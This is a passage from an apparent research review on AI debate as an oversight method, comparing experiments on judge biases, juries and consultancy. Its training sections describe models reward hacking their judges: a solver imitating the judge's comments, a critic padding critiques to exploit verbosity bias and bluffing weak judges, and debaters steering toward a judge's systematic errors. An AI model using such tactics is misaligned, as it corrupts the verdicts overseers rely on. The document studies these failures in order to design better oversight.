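The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third condition, where they trained Alice on them directly. On new problems, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% after training on the correct answers. Debate recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the baseline and the third condition. That percentage is approximate, because the researchers ran the third condition only once. They also estimated a 99.9% chance that debate was better than the baseline, but they acknowledge that this is too high, because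 they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference after Alice's accuracy peaked was more important, because on tasks without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training. In the baseline, the judge gave Alice higher and higher rewards while her accuracy fell. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When most solutions are correct, a judge that accepts almost everything can still have high accuracy. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 72 of those and 24 of the 27 wrong ones is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.22. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and 12 of the wrong ones has the same accuracy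 but a coefficient of 0.37. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so Alice had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. A baseline with the same reductions would show how much this contributed.

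They checked whether learning had stopped by having Alice and Bob play against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. A steady win rate in self-play can't show this, because both players may be improving at the same speed. Bob seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%, which is consistent with her accuracy levelling off.

### How the players exploited the judge

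In the baseline, Alice learned to write with unearned authority and to imitate the comments of other participants, including the judge. The imitation appeared in about 90% of her solutions after 30% of training and in almost all after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice did not show the same behaviour late in debate training, although she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

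In early trials without a word limit, Bob, the critic, exploited the judge's verbosity bias by making his critiques much longer, and he soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these trials. The researchers then penalised critiques for each word over a limit. They tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and training was similarly stable with all three. They think critics will exploit current judges unless something restricts them.

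The limit did not remove the judge's other biases. With 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. A short limit can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error. The limit did not apply to Alice's solutions, so a judge with a verbosity bias could still reward her for writing more.

Bob developed the same adversarial style whether the prompt told him to be honest and confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. Experimenters can't rely on a prompt to prevent a tactic that the judge keeps rewarding.

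Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in most tests of model judges outside debate, did not help either. In a preliminary test, the model learned to exploit this setup faster than it did a judge that saw a single solution. Critics that stayed fixed while Alice trained did no better than the baseline. The researchers conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

Their experiments with less data suggest why models learn such tricks so easily. With only a fifth of the problems, training on correct answers carried over much less well to new problems, while training on the judge's verdicts was less affected. Mathematical skills are often specific to a type of problem, but a judge that favors confident writing may reward it on every problem. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a related failure outside debate, in models trained on their own verdicts without a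 reference answer.

### A rebuttal, or just the last word?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to bluff, and the judge often accepted his bluffs. When Alice could write a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts remained more reliable, and she became nearly as accurate as in ordinary debates with the stronger judge. The rebuttal gave no such advantage with the stronger judge.

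Adding a rebuttal also gives Alice the last speech, which would otherwise be Bob's. If the weak judge favours the most recent speech, the rebuttal could help simply by moving this advantage from Bob to Alice and offsetting his other advantages. To separate this effect from the effect of answering Bob, an experimenter could give Alice a closing speech written before she sees his critique. Any further improvement from a real rebuttal would have to come from her answer to the critique.

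Brown-Cohen and Kenton think Bob has a clear advantage because he can respond to a finished solution, but they don't see this as entirely bad. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob, so they don't need him to be honest. A critic who attacks every solution may still push Alice to write better ones.

### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with a similar design. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge got worse. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on MATH, an easier set of problems on which both the solver and the judge were already close to their limits. They also limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider an artificial handicap.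 The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which change made the critic less harmful in the other study.

A solver can improve under a bad judge because training depends on the difference between the rewards for good and bad solutions. For example, if the judge accepts a correct solution with log-odds of 2 and a wrong one with log-odds of 0, and a critic lowers both by the same amount, the difference in log-odds is still 2.

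| Critic's effect on the log-odds | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| −2 | 50% | 12% | 38 points |
| −4 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

In the last row, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still earns more than a wrong one. The solver can keep learning, though more slowly because the difference is smaller. This depends on the critic's tricks working equally well against correct and wrong solutions. If they work better against correct ones, for example because those are longer and give the critic more to object to, the difference could disappear or reverse.

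Whether it matters that a judge rejects too many answers also depends on what the debate is for. A developer who keeps only the solver after training may tolerate such a judge, but someone who uses the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer can't.

### Systematic errors and juries

Training can also teach debaters which claims a judge gets wrong. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, the debaters break a question into smaller claims until the judge can settle one directly. A judge might assess 95% of such claims correctly, yet decide most debates wrongly if the dishonest side can steer each debate towards the other 5%. The judge's accuracy on the worst claims a debater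 can reach therefore matters more than its average accuracy. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate, so using people as judges would not remove the problem.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that juries of diverse judges could reduce the debaters' incentive to exploit a judge's bias. If the reward is the average vote of three judges and a trick raises only one judge's support by 30 points, the reward rises by 10. The jury doesn't help if all three judges share the bias.

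*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested juries of language models that read a debate and then discussed it. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse panels of seven. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference. The diverse panels varied in both model and assigned personality, so the study can't show which kind of diversity helped.

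Nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these juries. Even if a diverse panel resists ordinary debaters, its members might share a weakness that debaters would learn to exploit through training. A proper test of the proposal would therefore train debaters against the panel and compare them with debaters trained against one of its members.

### What to measure during training

Neither of the two main training studies measured every bias over time. Arnesen and colleagues tracked quotations and repetition, but randomised the order instead of tracking its effect. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability and described changes in style, but the solution always came before the critique in their setup, so they couldn't test the effect of order by swapping the two.

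An experimenter can save copies of the debaters at regular intervals during training and have each copy debate the same questions with known answers. Recording speech length separately for the correct and wrong sides would show whether both sides' speeches get longer. If only the wrong side's do, the judge may be rewarding padding that helps wrong answers win, or the wrong side may need more words to make its case. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can shorten those speeches without removing claims or quotations and have them judged again.

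For simultaneous debates, the experimenter can also have the judge evaluate each saved copy's transcripts in both orders and measure how often the verdict flips. The judge does not change during training, so a rise in the flip rate must come from the debates or from random variation. The debaters may be exploiting answer order, but verdicts also flip more often when the arguments are evenly matched. Comparing transcripts on which the judge is equally confident, after averaging the two orders, would help separate these explanations.

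A judge from another model family should also evaluate a sample of debates from every training stage. If a debater's win rate keeps rising with the training judge but not with the second judge, the debater has probably learned to exploit weaknesses specific to the training judge. If both win rates rise while accuracy falls, the judges probably share a weakness, which only the answer key can reveal.

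## Which published debate results hold once the biases are controlled

None of the main debate experiments fully controlled order, length and judge family together. They left different gaps, however, so a result that appears in several of them is harder to blame on one bias. Besides the 2024 studies by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, three experiments from 2026 provide most of the evidence:

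- Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge check another model's answer.
- Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people and models the same question before and after a debate.
- Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with a protocol in which two models try to settle their disagreement together.

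| Experiment | Answer order | Length | Judge's model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Judged every transcript in both orders | Capped debates and consultancies at 900 words each | Gave the same transcripts to judges from three companies |
| Kenton and colleagues | Randomised it, with fresh debates for some reversals | Asked for at most 150 words per turn, so debates had about twice as much argument | Used Google and OpenAI judges for Gemini debaters |
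| Elasky and colleagues | Had one answer to accept or reject, always shown before the critic's reply | Gave each speech a fixed budget, but debate had an extra speaker | Took every judge from the debaters' family |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Showed model judges every debate in both orders | Asked for at most 100 words per turn | Used judges from five companies for debate, but only a Claude judge for consultancy with Claude |
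| Jiang and colleagues | Averaged both orders for debate and randomised the other protocols | Limited debate arguments to 150 words | Used one unrelated judge and one related to a single debater |

Two other studies relied mainly on human judges, so they provide less evidence about model biases. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael and colleagues, debates between people helped the judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help them. Judges in that study could end a discussion early, so its length was not fixed. Carro and colleagues (2026) cite the study as a precedent for swapping the order of the arguments.

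For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19 and had them assess claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In a further test, they gave model judges claims about the climate.

### Debate against consultancy

On hidden-text tasks, debate still beats ordinary consultancy after controls for order, length and judge family. But much of its lead comes from ordinary consultancy being a weak baseline, and the lead can disappear when the consultant chooses its own answer.

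Khan and colleagues report these accuracies on QuALITY:

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Order bias probably doesn't explain the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy with model judges. If the evidence were equally strong in both, and order bias alone lowered consultancy accuracy from 76% to 54%, the consultancy bias in the log-odds model would have to be about 3.5. The judge would then score 99% in one order and 9% in the other. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy changed far less than that when the researchers swapped the answers. Kenton and colleagues also found that order bias tends to be stronger in debate, which would shrink debate's lead.

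Neither transcript length nor a preference for the consultant's model family can explain the whole gap between debate and consultancy, because both protocols had the same length cap and debate also beat consultancy with judge models from other companies.

Kenton and colleagues found the same lead for debate over consultancy, both on hidden-text tasks and on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Their debates also contained more text than their consultancies, but the results of one-round debates suggest that the extra text did not cause the lead. The result for their single task with images is unclear, because they report in the main text that consultancy was significantly worse on it but make an exception for it in an appendix. According to Carro and colleagues (2026), Rahman and colleagues also found debate ahead of consultancy.

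### How much of the lead comes from a bad baseline

A judge that always believed an ordinary consultant would score exactly 50%, and the model judges' 54% is not much better.

Two problems could produce such a low score. The judge may be biased toward trusting whoever is speaking, or it may never see the evidence against a false answer, so that even an unbiased judge would struggle. For example, a consultant defending a false account of a burglary can quote the witness who saw a red car and leave out the two who saw a blue one.

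Model judges' mistakes in consultancy seem to have been systematic. In Khan and colleagues' test, majority voting over repeated GPT-4-Turbo verdicts helped in debate but lowered accuracy in consultancy by up to half a point. Voting cancels random mistakes but keeps the ones a judge makes every time. Either trust in the consultant or missing evidence could cause these repeated mistakes.

Missing evidence was the larger problem for human judges. The researchers read all 161 transcripts that people misjudged and could assign more than one cause to each mistake. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge sided with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence in only 14%.

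Showing the judge two consultants who argue separately for opposite answers can remove both problems without a debate. In the training experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, this closed 7 points of the 9-point gap between consultancy and debate. Jiang and colleagues found that two separate consultants did better than debate (57.0% against 49.2%), although the two protocols used different judging instructions. Debate's lead over a single consultant is therefore well supported, but there isn't good evidence that letting the two sides answer each other helps.

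### When the consultant chooses its answer

Open consultancy removes the handicap of an assigned answer by letting the AI argue for the one it chooses. In Kenton and colleagues' data, the AI's choice was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of questions without hidden text and 71% of questions with images, so a judge that always agreed with the AI would have the same accuracy.

In open debate, one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent defends the other. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while weaker judges were less accurate in debate. But when the AI had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed the error much more often in debate.

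Which protocol wins on accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right, as these invented figures show:

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct answer | 95% | 85% |
| Judge rejects a wrong answer | 15% | 50% |
| Judge accuracy when the AI is right 84% of the time | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| Judge accuracy when the AI is right 50% of the time | 55.0% | 67.5% |

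The protocols tie when the AI is right about 78% of the time. Above that, trusting the AI gives better results on average, even though the judge accepts most of its mistakes. Someone who uses the verdicts to train the AI may still prefer debate, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the AI for the mistake.

Kenton and colleagues made this comparison by selecting existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The questions the model got wrong are probably harder than average, which makes its mistakes harder for the judge to catch in either protocol.

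### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues did not force any model to argue for a wrong answer. A model stronger than the judge, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution. In debate, a second copy of the same model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the proposer. The judge labeled the solution correct or incorrect.

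They scored the judge with macro-F1, which penalises it for giving every solution the same label. The F1 score for one label is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

For the label "incorrect", a hit is a wrong solution the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct solution it rejects, and a miss is a wrong solution it accepts. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect".

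Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 56 of the correct solutions and 16 of the wrong ones is equally accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.64.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Debate's lead in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
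| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three leads are statistically significant. The researchers conclude that any lead in the last two pairings is probably no larger than about 3 to 5 points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. When gpt-oss-20b judged solutions correctly, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, where it tended to summarise what the critic had said instead. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

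Length does not explain debate's gains over consultancy. With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, a debate cut down to the solution and the critic's first message scored 84.6, while a full consultancy with two rounds of speeches scored 69.2. The effect of self-preference remains untested.

### Why judges endorse a lone advocate

In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points and barely changed the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected. So part of debate's advantage comes from undoing the effect of a one-sided defence.

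On the puzzles, the proposer's one-sided explanation helped judges recognise correct solutions that they would otherwise have rejected. But it also made wrong solutions look right, because judges followed the proposer's reasoning and had no competing rule to try. A critic supplies a competing rule or points out a row of the puzzle that the proposed pattern doesn't fit.

An experiment by Carro and colleagues (2026) shows more directly how a lone speaker sways a judge. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false belief about a topic, then had it choose between two statements before and after a consultancy. The consultant defended each statement half the time. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with the false belief. Both groups moved towards 50%, as expected if they sometimes gave way to whatever the consultant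 said. In debate, the first group's accuracy rose slightly, to 93%, and the second group's fell from 13% to 8%. After hearing both sides, the judges mostly kept their original belief, whether it was true or false.

The judge's prompt and ability also affect how misleading a lone advocate is. Elasky and colleagues had a stronger judge re-evaluate the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts and tried a simpler prompt with both judges. The simpler prompt left out the original's instructions that the judge distrust the proposer's defence, check an example itself and demand a concrete failure before rejecting a solution. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 100.

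| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate's score hardly changes, so almost all the variation in its lead comes from changes in consultancy's score. The simpler prompt removes about half of the original 14-point lead. An experimenter who tunes the judge's prompt for debate and then reuses it for consultancy could accidentally create a lead of several points.

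### Debate against direct answering

With the biases controlled, debate still outperforms direct answering on tasks where the judge cannot see the source text. Results on other tasks are mixed, and order bias may be obscuring some real gains.

On QuALITY, a model judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored 92.5% with the full story, 75.6% with debate and 48% with neither. Debate therefore recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story, while consultancy recovered about 13%.

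The biases cannot easily explain this gain, because the orders were balanced and the debates used self-play. But its size depends heavily on the task. A judge that has not read the story can do little better than chance, so every relevant quotation gives it new information. Kenton and colleagues found similar gains on two more hidden-text tasks, although their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing. Every judge did better still when it could read the source.

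The gain mostly disappears when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In Kenton and colleagues' tests without hidden text, debate beat direct answering with GPT-3.5 as judge (p = .037), but the difference was not significant with Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. Because only one of the four judges showed a gain, and a modest one, these tests are weak evidence that debate helps. Khan and colleagues had similar results in earlier trials, where GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks. Debate beat the best single-model method only on TruthfulQA.

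These weak results do not prove that debate is useless without hidden text. The stronger order bias that Kenton and colleagues found in debate could hide a real gain of a few points, as in the log-odds model. Checking this would require judging the same transcripts in both orders and averaging the log-odds.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 debates on formal logic, the mistake came from the judge's faulty reasoning, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Half of the 12 debates on common misconceptions involved ambiguous questions. This suggests that poor reasoning causes more errors than answer order or length. But a judge that favours the first answer can also write a faulty argument for it, and only a second verdict with the order swapped would reveal this.

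### Judges before and after a debate

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested debate without hidden text on newer models. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate, so the first choice serves as the direct-answering baseline.

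| Judge | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The gain for people may be smaller than 16 points. Their starting accuracy of 41.3% was about 9 points below that of the study's other groups of human judges. If some of them were guessing and had been unlucky, their accuracy would have risen when they guessed again, with or without a debate. A second group, whose members later discussed the question, is a fairer test. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading the debate, before any discussion. That 11-point gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .118), but it is about the size one would expect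 if luck explained part of the first group's gain.

People who read a consultancy instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate ended about 9 points ahead, but the reported percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points either way.

For GPT-5.2, the improvement is a net 11 of 198 verdicts. The judge saw each debate in two orders, and the significance test appears to treat the two verdicts as independent. Both verdicts rest on the same question and arguments, so p = .044 probably overstates the evidence. The other strong models had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly.

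Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after the debate, and it was the only judge in the table from the debaters' own family. Simple self-preference cannot explain the drop, because the same model wrote both sides. A shared misconception could explain it if Opus 4.5's arguments for a false statement relied on an error that Sonnet 4 also makes. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them. Rerunning the debates with GPT or Gemini debaters would help separate these explanations, though the drop could also be due to chance.

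Gemma 3 4B's score fell to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. A judge that always sided with the first speaker would also score 50% when every debate appears in both orders. The two verdicts already recorded for each debate are enough to calculate the flip rate, which would show whether Gemma's verdicts depended on position or became random.

### Juries

Combining the judgements of several people helped more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues (2026) pooled individual verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028 for both increases). Discussion after the debate left human accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.2%. The pooled groups reuse verdicts from the two human groups above, so their results don't independently confirm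 that debate works.

Model juries gained less. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with majority voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting, but neither change was significant. These panels started much lower than Sonnet 4 on its own because some members were prompted to hold false beliefs.

Forcing a panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer. Members in the minority changed their vote 54% of the time, compared with 5% for the majority. When agreement was optional, minority members gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (26% against 18%). In panels of different models, they gave up a wrong answer more often than a correct one.

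The researchers randomised which members spoke first and reversed the order in the second round, so a fixed preference for early or late speakers is unlikely to explain these shifts. Voting without discussion avoids the pressure to conform.

### A debate result no better than chance

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the debates added nothing on average beyond narrowing the judges' options. The weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Their accuracy rose from 19.6% when answering directly to 49.2% with debate. However, they chose among all the options when answering directly, while the debate drew their attention to just two. A judge that ignored the arguments and picked between those two at random would score 50%.

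In an alternative to debate called disagreement resolution, each model identifies the main point in dispute and may switch to the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds. Judge accuracy was 62.1%, 12.9 points higher than with debate. But always choosing the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%.

A better test uses questions balanced so that each model was right about half the time. Across its twelve combinations of models, judge and benchmark, disagreement resolution averages 58.8% accuracy and debate 42.4%. Order bias alone cannot push debate below 50%, because the results are averaged over both orders. The judges must sometimes have rejected both answers or found the wrong side more convincing.

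Disagreement resolution also gives the judge's biases little chance to affect the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. This protects the result from order bias, but it also means the judge is unlikely to catch an error that both models accept. The researchers assume that the models are honest and say that both protocols are vulnerable if they are not.

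Judge family matters less here than the design might suggest. On the hardest benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 34.7% when it judged debates between GPT-4o, a related model, and Claude Sonnet 4, and 32.6% when neither debater was an OpenAI model. Self-preference therefore need not explain the first score, even though it is close to the 36.4% that GPT-4o-mini would get by always siding with GPT-4o.

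### Persuasive debaters and accurate judges

If more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate, developers could train models to win debates without an answer key. That premise holds on QuALITY after controlling for order bias and self-preference, and partly holds after controlling for verbosity bias. The evidence from other tasks is much weaker.

Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters in cross-play on one set of questions and measured judge accuracy in self-play on another. Judges were more accurate when debaters had higher Elo ratings, and these debaters also gained more from defending the correct answer. Consultants showed the opposite trend, because selecting the most convincing arguments helped the wrong side more.

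A trick that works equally well for true and false answers gives neither side an advantage in self-play. The rise in accuracy therefore means that the more persuasive debaters also did something that helped the correct side more than the incorrect one.

The most likely explanation is evidence, since the better debaters used more verified quotations. A debater's underlying model was the strongest predictor of its rating, so part of the trend may reflect that GPT-4-Turbo finds better passages than GPT-3.5. However, accuracy also rose when the researchers kept the same model and selected from more drafts, up to 16. With 32 drafts, persuasiveness stopped rising, perhaps because they had also made the drafts more random.

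The trend appeared with judges from two companies, so it does not depend on one model's preference for its own family. Human accuracy followed the trend only roughly, since two debaters with very different ratings led to similar human accuracy.

The word limits still left some differences in length. Extra words could raise a debater's rating without making it better at defending the truth, which would obscure the trend. If longer speeches held more quotations, the extra words could also create part of the trend. Comparing debaters of different skill whose speeches have exactly the same length and number of quotations would settle this, but nobody has published that analysis.

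Kenton and colleagues found a weaker relationship between debaters' ratings and judge accuracy. On hidden-text tasks, debaters with higher ratings led to somewhat higher judge accuracy, and the advantage of arguing for the truth grew slightly. On the other tasks, ratings and accuracy varied little between debaters, and there was no clear trend.

Part of the difference between the studies may be statistical. Khan and colleagues' debaters each took part in more than 2,300 cross-play debates. Kenton and colleagues sampled 512 debates for five debaters across all nine tasks. If they divided these evenly, each debater appeared in only about 68 debates on hidden-text tasks, so its win rate has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. Kenton and colleagues also based their ratings on opening arguments alone, so the ratings could not reflect a debater's skill at exposing lies.

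The judges' model family is also a problem in the second study. If the Google judges underrated GPT-3.5 because of its style, GPT-3.5's point would be too far left on a graph of accuracy against rating. With only five points, one misplaced point can change the slope considerably.
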